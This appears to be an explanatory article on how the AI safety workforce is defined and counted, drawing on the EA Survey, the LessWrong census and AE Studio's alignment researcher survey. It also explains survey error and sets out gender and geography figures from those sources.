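# Surveys and data sources on who works in AI safety

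## What it means to count AI safety researchers

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. In the narrow sense, it is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, usually at organizations or in programs that describe themselves as AI safety. In the broad sense, it includes any research on making AI reliable, secure, fair, explainable or controllable, wherever people do it. Some of the work is technical research on AI systems themselves, and the rest is policy, governance, advocacy and field-building (recruiting and training newcomers). Funders, training programs and critics of the field want to know how many people do this work, where they are and what backgrounds they have. Nobody keeps a register of them, so the available figures come from surveys, application records, staff pages and the author lists of papers. Whoever compiles such a source must first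 decide whom to include.

### Why no official count exists

Governments count workers by occupation, using a fixed list. In the United States, that list is the Standard Occupational Classification. Every federal agency that publishes occupational data for statistical purposes must use it, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*. The current version dates from 2018 and has no entry for AI safety, so federal agencies mostly count technical safety researchers as computer and information research scientists, and policy staff under several other occupations.

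The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) is being revised, but under the timetable in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*, agencies will not start using the new list until 2028, so even a newly added occupation would yield no data for some years. The bureau also asks people who propose a new occupation whether it has professional associations or unions. Doctors have both, as well as licensing boards that keep lists of them. AI safety research requires neither a license nor membership in an association.

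There is also no settled definition of AI safety, in research or in public policy, on which to base a count. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find no consensus on what makes a research topic AI safety. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* compares the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill on large AI models, and concludes that the two rest on fundamentally different ideas of what "safe" means.

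### Rules for deciding who counts

The crudest method is to count people whose job title mentions AI safety or alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), but few employers use such titles. Another method is to list AI safety organizations and count their staff. One total for 2025, about 1,100 full-time equivalents, comes from a list of this kind. Counting by employer works well for small nonprofits, but badly for universities and for companies where a safety team sits among thousands of other employees.

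Another rule is to count by publication topic. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is a data project at Georgetown University. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, using "a very broad definition" that also covered security and related concerns. The figure is for articles, not people, and many of their authors would not say they work in AI safety.

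A fourth criterion is time spent, measured in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so two half-time workers count as one. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours combined this with a fifth criterion, motive, when it estimated in December 2022 that about 400 people worked directly on reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning one that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The estimate excluded people still training for such work, as well as safety and ethics research directed at other risks, even where that research might help indirectly. Even under the same guidelines, three separate calculations gave averages of 196, 267 and 580 FTE for the technical part alone.

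Motive is easier to check for papers than for people, who have to be asked. The literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) started with 2,783 candidate papers and kept 383. One reason for excluding a paper was that its stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms.

The last rule, self-identification, also requires asking researchers, and their answers change as labels go in and out of fashion. A researcher quoted in the essay *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* said they did alignment, but "not that crazy safety stuff". According to the essay, the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

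Four invented people show how the rules work.

- An interpretability researcher at an AI company studies the inner workings of language models full time and publishes some of the results at conferences. Her title is "research scientist". She took the job because the puzzle interested her, and she says that she works in AI safety.
- A university professor spends two days a week on robustness, making image classifiers withstand deliberately altered inputs, and publishes at conferences. He wants reliable software and never uses the label "AI safety".
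- A fairness researcher at a university works full time on bias in credit scoring, publishes at conferences and calls the field AI ethics.
- A policy analyst at an AI governance think tank writes full time about rules for advanced AI, in reports on the think tank's website. Fear of a catastrophe brought her there, and she considers herself part of AI safety.

| Rule | Interpretability researcher | Robustness professor | Fairness researcher | Policy analyst | Total |
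|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title mentions safety or alignment | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Employer is on a list of AI safety organizations or teams | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Conference papers on a safety topic | Yes | Yes | Only if fairness counts as safety | No | 2 or 3 |
| Time spent on safety, in FTE | 1 | 0.4 | 0, or 1 if fairness counts | 1 | 2.4 or 3.4 |
| Motive is to prevent a catastrophe | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |
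| Self-identification | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |

Two rules can give the same total but count different people. The employer rule and the narrow topic rule each count two people, but only the interpretability researcher is counted under both. The motive rule excludes her, although it would include a colleague who did identical work out of fear of catastrophe. The choice of rule also affects the field's measured composition. If the share of women differs between fairness research and interpretability research, moving the boundary of "AI safety" changes its share of women even if no one joins or leaves.

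The number of AI safety researchers in a dataset depends on the definition used. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected papers from twelve machine learning, language processing and specialist conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. Of the 20,690 people who wrote these papers, a keyword classification found that 9,634 had written only on safety, 7,264 only on ethics and 3,792 on both. A count of safety authors could therefore be 9,634, 13,426 if it includes those who wrote on both, or 20,690 if it defines safety broadly enough to include ethics. More than three quarters of the authors appear on just one paper in the set, which is weak evidence of a career. Only 1,233 of the safety-only authors have at least two papers.

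### The dispute over narrow and broad definitions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of human extinction from AI for more than a decade, wants separate names for preventing extinction and for making banks' algorithms lend fairly. "It is usually wiser to think about different problems differently," he told Albergotti (2024) in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit long concerned with existential risk, likewise asked people to name the specific harm they mean. Albergotti, a technology journalist, agrees. He compares a broad definition of AI safety to making the US workplace-safety agency also prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions, which he argues no single body could do. He also argues that grouping bioweapons with the diversity of generated images would expose work on both to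 partisan quarrels.

80,000 Hours counts narrowly because it wants to know how neglected one problem is, and including people who work on other problems would inflate the figure.

Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputes the history behind the narrow view. She told Albergotti that academic researchers and companies' trust-and-safety teams worked on safe algorithms from the start with a broad idea of safety, and that others later tried to narrow it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a "Safety Conception", under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They contrast it with the "Catastrophic Conception", which they find in the self-descriptions of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, and of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for researchers. They think a good definition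 should explain why the field's central projects belong together and should help to reduce harm. Harm reduction links those projects to work on bias, misinformation and privacy. The definition also influences which research gets priority and which experts policymakers listen to. Research on legitimate power, or on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, can still fall outside the Safety Conception.

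Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also object that defining the field by existential risk may shut out researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the existential scenarios against safety measures in general. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours estimate similarly complained that counting researchers by motive leaves out some whose work is technically indistinguishable from work that is counted.

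The evidence for either side is weaker than the arguments. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found a wide range of ordinary engineering work on safety, but they had searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", and a search for "robust" returns robustness research whether or not its authors consider themselves safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people from the same camp, which favors counting the two communities separately, but 51% of the authors in that network had matched keywords from both camps.

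Official definitions of AI safety also change. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave it a remit running from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. In February 2025 the technology secretary renamed it the AI Security Institute and told Parliament in a letter that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech (Kyle, 2025). A count based on employer would include the institute's staff both before and after the change, but a count based on research topic might not.

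### Errors in surveys and counts

Suppose everyone agreed on a definition and the field had 1,000 members, 200 of them women. A survey could still get the share of women wrong in several ways.

The surveyor first needs a **sampling frame**, the list or channel used to reach members of the population. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) gives the example of a list of addresses for a postal survey. A survey of AI safety researchers might use a conference's mailing list.

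**Coverage error** occurs when the frame omits part of the population or includes outsiders. The conference list may omit researchers who never attend and include students who only came to look around. Counts of papers can have the same error. ETO's figures omit articles published only in Chinese, so they may understate China's part in the field.

A **self-selected sample** consists of people who chose to answer an open invitation, such as a survey link on a forum, rather than people drawn at random from a frame. OPRE (2024), a research office of the US government, points out that coverage error is hard even to define for such samples because no frame exists. Baker, Blumberg and colleagues (2010), in *AAPOR Report on Online Panels*, advise researchers to avoid volunteer panels when they need accurate population values. Their evidence concerns commercial panels of the general public, but a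 forum link has the same weakness. The report also mentions an easier case, a specialized population with a complete email list, such as the employees of one company. A single AI laboratory could survey its staff that way, but the field as a whole has no such list.

**Non-response bias** occurs when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Suppose a surveyor manages to invite all 1,000 people in a field, 200 of whom are women, and 28% of the women answer but only 18% of the men. The respondents are then 56 women and 144 men, so women make up 28% of the sample but only 20% of the field.

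**Missing answers** are blanks left by people who otherwise took part. If 20 of the 200 respondents skip the gender question and 50 of the other 180 are women, the published share of women is 28%. The share among all 200 could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the 20 are women, to 35%, if all of them are.

A **95% confidence interval** shows how far a survey result might be from the true value because of chance in who was sampled. If a surveyor drew many random samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a share p among n respondents, the usual approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.28 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 22% to 34%, which excludes the true 20%.

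The formula measures only chance error, so adding respondents does not fix the problem. In a field ten times larger with the same response rates, 2,000 people would answer and the interval would narrow to between 26% and 30%, but the estimate would be just as wrong. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, documents a real case. In May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated first-dose vaccination among US adults by 17 percentage points, with intervals too small to see on a chart. The intervals from a panel of about 1,000 people, recruited at random by postal address, contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

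Bradley and colleagues use a formula that splits the error of a survey average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the number of respondents, and σ is the spread of answers in the population. ρ is the correlation between whether a person takes part and how that person answers. Random sampling keeps it close to zero. In the invented survey, ρ is 0.1, the square root is 2 and σ is 0.4, so even this small correlation produces the error of 8 points. A surveyor could not detect the correlation without an outside benchmark.

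Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose that pollsters report a "total margin of error", which combines chance error with the largest plausible bias, but few do. The pollster Langer (2026) reminded an AAPOR conference that the association itself calls a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading". The 90% interval of 200 to 1,000 people that 80,000 Hours gave for its estimate is neither kind of margin. It expresses the estimator's judgment about uncertain inputs and is not based on a random sample.

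### From ratios to shares

Sources often report gender as a ratio of men to women. If there are r men for every woman, the share of women is 1/(1 + r). A ratio of 9 to 1 means that women make up 10%, not one ninth, and a ratio of 2.6 to 1 means 28%. The formula holds when a source counts only men and women. In a group of 70 men, 25 women and 5 nonbinary people, the ratio is 2.8 to 1 and the formula gives 26%, but women make up 25% of the group.

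Before comparing two such shares, a reader needs to know who could have been included in each source. One of the oldest sources is the effective altruism (EA) community, a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. Many early AI safety researchers came from it.

| Kind of evidence | Population it observes | Usual inclusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of the EA community | People whom EA channels reach and who choose to answer | Self-identification |
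| Direct surveys of AI safety researchers | People within the organizers' reach who answer | Self-identification or employer |
| Training program records | Applicants to one program, and those it admits | Application or admission |
| Headcounts | Staff of the organizations on the compiler's list | Employer, sometimes time spent |
| Author affiliations | Authors of papers in the chosen conferences or databases | Topic of publications |
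| Baseline figures | A larger comparison group, such as computer science PhD graduates | Degree, job or publication, regardless of safety |

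## Surveys of the effective altruism community

The EA Survey has collected information about people in the effective altruism movement since 2014. It began as a project of the nonprofit Rethink Charity, according to *Effective Altruism Survey*, a reference page on the movement's forum. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, now runs it. Respondents include people who donate to malaria charities, campaign for farm animals or have only read a few articles about EA, so the overall results don't describe the AI safety field specifically.

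### How the survey finds its respondents

The most recent full survey opened on 9 December 2024. Sleegers and Moss (2024), in *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, invited anyone who "broadly" identified with EA or engaged with the community, "however loosely". They planned to close the survey on 31 December but said they might extend it. The main part took about ten minutes, and one randomly chosen respondent would receive $1,000 to give to charity.

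The EA Survey recruits respondents through EA forums, social media, local groups and partner organizations, according to Rethink Priorities' funding appeal, *2024 version of the EA Survey*. In 2024, 29.4% of respondents came through an email sent directly to them, 18.5% through 80,000 Hours and 14.6% through Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people interested in EA and AI. The sample is self-selected, and its response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw an invitation.

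The mix of channels through which respondents reach the survey affects the results. In the full 2024 sample, 15.8% of respondents had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours. Excluding everyone who reached the questionnaire through 80,000 Hours lowered that figure to 11.5%. Excluding those who came from Astral Codex Ten lowered the share who had first heard of EA there from 8.4% to 4.6%.

The team did not publish the same check for gender, but a rough calculation shows that one blogger's decision about whether to link to the survey could change the share of women by more than two percentage points. In the blog's 2025 reader survey, 87.8% of respondents were male and 12.1% female, according to *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*. If the people the blog sent to the EA Survey had the same gender balance, excluding them would raise the share of women from 26.3% to about 29%.

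The full EA Survey has appeared in 2014, 2015, 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2024, with a smaller supplement in 2023, although it is often described as annual. After the 2024 survey, the team planned an interim survey for 2025 and the next full one for 2026. The team also rotates questions to keep the questionnaire short. The 2024 version included questions about politics and diet but not religion, and questions about donations have been absent since 2020. Anyone looking for a trend therefore has to check that the question appeared each time with the same answer options.

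Respondents also rate their own engagement with EA on a five-point scale:

1. **No engagement:** they have heard of EA but do not follow it.
2. **Mild:** they have read a few articles, for example, or spent about five hours on the 80,000 Hours website.
3. **Moderate:** they subscribe to its podcast, say, or regularly attend a local group.
4. **Considerable:** they have attended an EA conference, had career coaching or organized a meetup.
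5. **High:** they are heavily involved and may work at an EA organization.

Most published comparisons combine the top two levels as "high engagement" and the other three as "low engagement". The scale measures attachment to the effective altruism movement, and people can work full time on AI safety without being attached to it. A safety engineer at an AI company who has never attended an EA event belongs at level 1 or 2, and she may not take the survey.

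### The 2024 results

The survey had 2,078 respondents. Of those who gave their gender, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women, 4% were nonbinary and 0.9% preferred to self-describe. Three quarters identified as white and 10.3% as Asian. The median age was 31.

These percentages exclude people who skipped the question. The gender figures cover 1,916 respondents and omit 162. Women could make up anywhere from 24% of all respondents, if none of the 162 are women, to 32%, if all of them are. The published 95% confidence interval, 24.2% to 28.4%, is narrower than that range and does not account for self-selection either.

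The education figures also depend on who answered. Of the 1,652 respondents who named a university, almost 80% had attended one ranked in the top 200, and about 30% one in the top 25. The top-25 group is about 24% of the full sample. Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard were the most common universities. The survey team attributes this partly to EA's heavy recruiting there and partly to their being in English-speaking countries.

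Of the respondents, 34.4% lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom, 7.0% in Germany and 5.8% in the Netherlands. About 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries. The team first asked about origin in 2024 and found that 34.1% of respondents living in the United Kingdom and 62% of those living in Switzerland came from another country.

Almost a quarter of respondents were students, with a smaller share in the United States (15.5%) than in the United Kingdom (23.4%) or the rest of Europe (28.2%). A count of workers would ideally exclude students who are not yet working in the field. Excluding all students would raise the American share of respondents from 34% to about 38%.

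London had the most respondents of any city, with 6.7%, ahead of the San Francisco Bay Area with 5.7%. Washington had 3.8% and New York 3.3%, and most respondents lived outside the major hubs. London's lead over the Bay Area was only about 20 people, so one local organizer's outreach could reverse it. The survey team warns that local leaders' efforts to get people to respond can exaggerate or hide changes in a city's share.

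The problem is clearest in small communities. Estonia, with a population well under two million, supplied 37 respondents, nearly 2% of the total. Where a country that small has an active group, the organizer may know almost everyone involved in EA and can remind each of them to respond. Older communities have more people who no longer attend a group. Only 21.9% of American respondents and 25.8% of British ones belonged to a local group, compared with 40% to 80% in many other countries, and membership was especially low in the Bay Area. If many responses come from organizers' reminders, the survey probably undercounts people in the Bay Area, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

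### Changes since 2014

The survey's longest series covers gender and age. The number of responses in the table includes only people who answered the gender question.

| Year | Responses | Men | Women | White | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 863 | 75.9% | 22.5% | – | 25 |
| 2015 | 1,911 | 73.8% | 24.2% | – | 26 |
| 2017 | 1,160 | 71.8% | 26.1% | 88.5% | 27 |
| 2018 | 2,651 | 67.9% | 29.8% | 83.4% | 28 |
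| 2019 | 2,111 | 70.2% | 27.5% | 80.5% | 28 |
| 2020 | 1,621 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 81.5% | 27 |
| 2022 | 3,245 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 78.0% | 29 |
| 2024 | 1,916 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 75.0% | 31 |

The share of men fell until 2018 and has fluctuated since. The share of white respondents has fallen more steadily, by 13.5 points in seven years, and the median age has risen by six years since 2014.

Responses to the EA Survey's gender question fell by 41% between 2022 and 2024. The number of women who answered fell by 47% and the number of men by 39%, so the share of women dropped by three percentage points. Chance alone would rarely produce such a drop between two random samples of this size. But the EA Survey is not a random sample, and the share could have dropped because women left EA faster than men, because women who stayed were less willing to answer, or because the invitation reached fewer of them.

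The team can follow some individuals between surveys because about 90% of respondents log in or give an email address. When a reader suggested that people on the political left had abandoned EA after its scandals, the team checked on the 2022 respondents. About three quarters of those it could trace did not reappear in 2024, and people on the left were missing at about the same rate as people in the center. Some of the missing people may have left the movement, but others may have ignored the survey or used a new address. The trend from 2022 to 2024 therefore compares two largely different groups of volunteers. Respondents who had joined EA more recently included more women and fewer white people than earlier cohorts. The survey team points out that EA may have recruited more women, or women may leave sooner, so that few remain in the older cohorts.

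The EA Survey team cannot correct its sample by giving extra weight to underrepresented groups, as national pollsters do using census data, because, in its words, "no one knows what the true composition of the EA community is". It suspects that less engaged people are less likely to respond. If so, the results overrepresent highly engaged people by an amount that nobody can calculate.

### From EA respondents to AI safety workers

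Even if the 2024 sample matched the EA community exactly, its figures would describe AI safety workers only if EAs who work on AI safety resembled other EAs, and if AI safety workers outside EA resembled those inside it.

The survey's career questions give some evidence on whether the gender balance among EAs varies by career. Research was the main career strategy of 20.2% of men and 14% of women. Applied to the 1,318 men and 504 women in the sample, those rates give about 266 men and 71 women. Men are therefore about 79% of the men and women pursuing research, compared with 72% of all men and women in the sample. This estimate assumes that men and women were equally likely to answer the career question. It also includes all kinds of research, such as work on global health and animal welfare.

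The same calculation gives very different results for other careers. "Earning to give" means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary.

| Main career strategy | Share of men choosing it | Share of women choosing it | Women among the men and women choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning to give | 17.2% | 9.9% | 18% |
| Research | 20.2% | 14.0% | 21% |
| Organization-building skills | 7.8% | 13.0% | 39% |
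| Community building | 5.0% | 8.5% | 39% |
| Communication | 4.1% | 7.5% | 41% |
| Whole sample | – | – | 28% |

AI safety employs researchers as well as people who run organizations, recruit newcomers and write for the public. If the pattern in EA as a whole holds among EAs in AI safety, women will make up a smaller share of researchers than of people in these other roles. Any estimate of the share of women in the field would then depend heavily on whether it includes non-technical staff.

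Older data point to an even larger imbalance in technical work. In the 2019 survey, Rethink Charity asked respondents in which areas they had at least three years of work experience or graduate study. Among men, 33% reported software engineering, compared with 10% of women. Given the gender balance of that year's survey, women made up about 11% of the men and women with a software background. Men and women reported management experience at almost the same rate. Technical AI safety recruits from software engineering and machine learning, so the share of women in EA overall is probably higher than their share among EAs who do technical safety work.

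However, Rethink Charity also compared respondents who had worked at an EA organization with those who had not, and found no significant association between having worked at one and gender or race. Those organizations worked on many causes, though, and the comparison combined all their roles.

None of the 2024 reports on demographics, geography, recruitment and cause priorities analyzes respondents who work on AI safety separately. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2024*, the index to the series, does not list a post on them among its planned topics either. The 2019 careers report comes closer, because Rethink Charity asked respondents which cause they were working on. AI risk came second, after improving rationality, decision-making and science, but the report does not give the gender, race or location of the people who chose AI risk.

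Readers would have learned little in 2019 even from a full breakdown of experienced technical researchers. Of the 1,206 people who answered the question about experience, 103 had a background in machine learning and only 13 had one in AI technical safety. If three of those 13 had been women, the share would have been 23%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0% to 46%. The three-year requirement also excluded most newcomers to the field, which was then very young.

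Rethink Priorities may still be able to identify AI safety workers in the 2024 data. It offers custom analyses to EA groups, often for free, and lists cause preference as one way to divide the sample. Cause preference would be a poor substitute for occupation, but if the questionnaire asked which cause people work on, as it did in 2019, the team could tabulate AI safety workers from existing data.

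Such a table would not settle whether AI safety workers outside EA resemble those inside it. Let e be the share of AI safety workers who belong to EA, a the share of women among those workers, and b the share of women among all other AI safety workers. The share of women in the field is then:

W = e × a + (1 − e) × b

Suppose half of the people working in AI safety are in EA, and 21% of that half are women, which is the figure for EA researchers of every kind. If women are 10% of the workers outside EA, they make up 15.5% of the field. If they are 40%, they make up 30.5%. The EA Survey can't measure either the share of the field that is in EA or the share of women among workers outside it, because people with no connection to EA have no reason to take the survey. Figures for the whole field have to come from people in the field. This is why AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment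 research, surveyed alignment researchers separately from its EA sample. It is also why the applicant gender figures from MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, are useful.

### Caring about AI risk and working on it

In the survey, about 1,850 respondents rated how much of EA's resources each cause should receive, from none to "top priority". Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that about 70% rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, roughly the same share as for global health and poverty. About 35% called AI risk a top priority. Only AI risk and animal welfare have risen steadily in the ratings since the survey first included them.

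Far fewer respondents work on AI safety than worry about AI risk. The 70% who gave AI risk a high rating amount to about 1,300 people, while research was the main career strategy of 18.5%, or about 380 people if everyone answered. Even if all of these researchers studied AI safety, most of the people worried about AI would be doing something else. They may be policy staff, donors, students or programmers at ordinary companies. Across all causes, only 28.7% of respondents said their main way of doing good was full-time work on an important cause.

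Respondents can rate several causes as a top priority, so the rating scale also makes them look more focused on a single cause than they are. For an earlier report in the series, *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, respondents divided a fixed pool of resources, giving an average of 29.7% to global health and development and 23.2% to AI risk. In 2024, the team asked about broader categories. According to Ballan, respondents gave 35.0% to longtermist causes, those concerned with the very long-term future, and 36.6% to near-term causes that help people. The longtermist category covered AI and other global catastrophic risks.

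Engagement predicted these opinions better than any demographic trait. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risk higher than less engaged ones did. Among the highly engaged, 42.4% said full-time work on an important cause was their main approach to doing good, compared with 11.7% of the less engaged. If less engaged people are less likely to take the survey, as the team suspects, the survey overstates both EAs' concern about AI and the proportion of EAs who work full time on a cause.

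Opinions about AI risk are also a poor guide to where people work on AI safety. Respondents in the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe rated AI risk higher than those in the United States did, although several of the largest AI companies, with their safety teams, are American.

### The LessWrong survey

LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, became one of the main places where people discussed the dangers of advanced AI. It was once a major route into EA. In 2014, 39.1% of EA Survey respondents had first heard of the movement there, but by 2024 fewer than 10% had.

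A volunteer runs the forum's survey, which he calls an unofficial census. The latest published results are from the census that opened in December 2024. He posted them in March 2025, according to *Surveys*, the forum's index of such projects. He ran another census a year after the 2024 one and planned to analyze it in January 2026, but the index still listed no results from it in June 2026.

The 2024 census had 279 respondents, half as many as in 2023 and less than a tenth of the 3,083 in 2016. The organizer said he had put less effort into publicizing it. The table compares its results with those of the EA Survey.

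| | EA Survey 2024 | LessWrong 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,078 | 279 |
| Men | 69% | 81% |
| Women | 26% | 12% |
| White | 75% | 82% |
| Median age | 31 | 31 |
| Living in the United States | 34% | 49% |
| Living in the United Kingdom | 14% | 7% |

The 12% figure for women in the LessWrong survey combines 18 cisgender and 14 transgender women among the 273 people who answered. A separate question about sex assigned at birth gave 8.4% female. Because the two questions give different figures, anyone quoting either figure should include the question.

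Active members were much more likely to take part than casual readers. About 27% of respondents had written a post that reached the forum's front page. The organizer did not believe the share was that high among LessWrong users in general and attributed it to the kind of person who takes the survey.

The census is slightly more relevant to AI safety than the EA Survey because it includes a question about membership in the "AI alignment" community. Of the 260 people who answered, 62 said yes and 75 chose "sorta". Only 41 respondents gave AI as their main field of work or study, so the alignment community extends beyond people who work in AI. That field category can also include people who build AI products and have no interest in safety. The organizer's summary does not break these answers down by gender. If the 62 people who said yes had the same gender balance as the rest of the sample,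 about seven would be women, too few for a useful estimate.

The two surveys' audiences overlap, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Of the LessWrong respondents, 26% counted themselves as members of the EA community and another 31% answered "sorta". Both surveys also depend on people who follow the same forums and blogs and choose to respond.

### Open Philanthropy's invited sample

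In 2020, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with close ties to EA, surveyed people who were doing longtermist work, or were interested in doing it, about what had led them to it. It chose whom to invite, whereas the EA Survey accepts anyone who opens the link.

An invitation list solves some of the problems of an open link. The surveyor knows who was invited, can remind those who have not replied, and can compare them with those who have. A local organizer cannot inflate a city's share by circulating the form. The list can still have coverage error, because a grantmaker is likely to know people who have applied for its money or whom its advisers recommend, and may miss a researcher at a company or a foreign university who has never needed a grant.

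Open Philanthropy's sample was closer to AI safety than the EA Survey's, but still broader than the field, because longtermist work also includes preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The survey is also out of date. It took place two years before the release of ChatGPT, when many of the people who now work on AI safety had not yet entered the field.

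## Direct surveys of AI safety researchers

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports the main survey aimed at alignment researchers. In early 2024 the company opened two similar surveys, one for people who do technical alignment research and one for EA members who do not. About 125 people answered the first and about 250 the second. Among the alignment researchers, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one.

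### Recruitment by forum post

Virtually all the respondents came from posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum that linked to a Google Form. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), the company's separate account of the alignment half, mentions only LessWrong. Anyone who followed the link could answer, so the sample is self-selected and has no response rate.

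In its recruitment post, AE Studio promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organization for every alignment researcher who completed the form. It also offered each researcher a personal report comparing their answers with the field's. By 9 March, the company's surveys had raised about $10,000, and it had stopped donating for new responses, though it still accepted them.

According to the published results, AE Studio donated only on behalf of "eligible" respondents, which for the alignment survey meant researchers with current grant funding. Taken literally, that rule excludes salaried staff at AI companies. Ineligible people could still answer, and AE Studio generally kept them in its analysis. Its donations for the alignment survey totaled $3,720, which at $40 each covers 93 people, or about three quarters of the sample. The others presumably did not qualify or answered too late.

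Most of the questionnaire was about personality, moral values and opinions on alignment, including guesses about what other researchers believed. Berg and colleagues call the project "descriptive and exploratory" and want others to replicate the findings in narrower studies.

### Nine men for every woman

| | Alignment researchers | EA members |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | About 125 | About 250 |
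| Men per woman | Almost 9 | About 2 |
| Age | Most under 30 | Most over 30 |
| Involved for two or more years | About 40% | About 65% |
| Politically progressive | About 55% | About 80% |
| Conservative | 4 people | 2 people |

In the alignment sample, 18% of respondents, or about 22 people, said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organization. The published account has no breakdown by ethnicity or country.

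Berg and colleagues also report that the alignment sample was 84% male. At nine men per woman, women made up about 9% of the sample, not 16%. The remaining 7%, or about eight people, gave another answer or none. Among men and women only, the share of women is 10%.

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, with p = 0.10 and n = 125, gives:

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90/125) = 0.10 ± 0.053

The interval runs from about 5% to 15%. The formula is rough here because the sample contained only about 12 women. The Wilson interval, which works better for small counts, runs from about 6% to 17%.

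Neither interval accounts for recruitment bias, since participation depended on reading LessWrong, noticing the post and being willing to fill in a long form.

Women could be 20% of alignment researchers but only 10% of the survey's respondents if they were 44% as likely as men to see the link and complete the form. The gender ratios of neighboring online communities differ by more than that. The 2024 EA Survey had 38 women for every 100 men, and that year's LessWrong survey had 15. Recruiting through LessWrong could therefore have halved the measured share of women, though women who work on alignment may read LessWrong as much as their male colleagues do.

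Comparing AE Studio's EA sample with the much larger EA Survey partly checks the company's method. AE Studio found about two men per woman, and the EA Survey found 2.3 in 2022 and 2.6 in 2024. The ages are also compatible, since most of AE Studio's EA respondents were over 30 and the EA Survey's median age was 31. Posting a link and offering a donation evidently did not deter women in EA. But the EA Survey is self-selected too, so the two could share a bias, and the comparison is little help in judging whether AE Studio missed women who work on alignment and don't read LessWrong.

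The gender difference between the company's two samples is too large to be explained by chance. Counting only men and women, women made up about 33% of one sample and 10% of the other, a gap of 23 points (95% interval roughly 15 to 31). Some of the gap may come from the different forums, but this is still the best evidence that the gender balance of EA members in general is a poor guide to that of technical alignment research.

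Berg and colleagues go further and argue for recruiting more women, partly because the women in the sample held different views. For example, they were more likely than the men to think alignment should draw on many disciplines, and slightly less likely to think it required a background in computer science, mathematics or engineering. These comparisons add little to the case for recruiting women, though that case may be good, because the sample included only about 12 women and one person changing her answer would move their result by eight percentage points.

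### The dispute over the sample

The sharpest criticism came from someone who had started the alignment survey and given up. He found it long and resented the compulsory questions. He also speculated, by his own account, that many researchers would ignore a survey from a for-profit company that was new to the field, or answer it less candidly. He guessed that the remaining respondents would mostly be junior, loosely attached to the field and often not fully employed in it, and that the "leaders" among them would run small or informal organizations.

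The company replied with three facts about the sample:

- The employers that respondents named included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models.
- About 80% of respondents were receiving some kind of funding for their work.
- About 75% had been doing the work for more than a year.

It also argued that the donation made the survey worth a busy person's time. A $40 donation for 15 minutes comes to $160 an hour. However, one respondent timed himself at 30 minutes, or $80 an hour, and thought he could have finished in 15 only by skipping the optional text questions.

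The reply rules out the idea that the respondents were mostly hobbyists, but it is weaker evidence against the charge that they were junior. If 75% had more than a year's experience and 40% had two years or more, then 35% were in their second year. Nearly half of the people the company cited as experienced therefore had less than two years' experience. Respondents could also be funded and still be new to the field, because a short training stipend counts as funding.

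The list of employers, which includes OpenAI, shows only that at least one respondent from each place chose to name it. Google DeepMind is not listed, but its staff may have answered without naming their employer. Several entries, including AI Safety Camp, MATS and the Astra Fellowship, are programs that bring people into the field.

AI Safety Camp, which organizes research projects for newcomers, was also the most popular recipient of the donations, chosen by 37 of the 93 people whose answers earned one. This is weak evidence that the camp's alumni made up much of the sample. The company pointed out that the camp had recently appealed for money and that only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with it.

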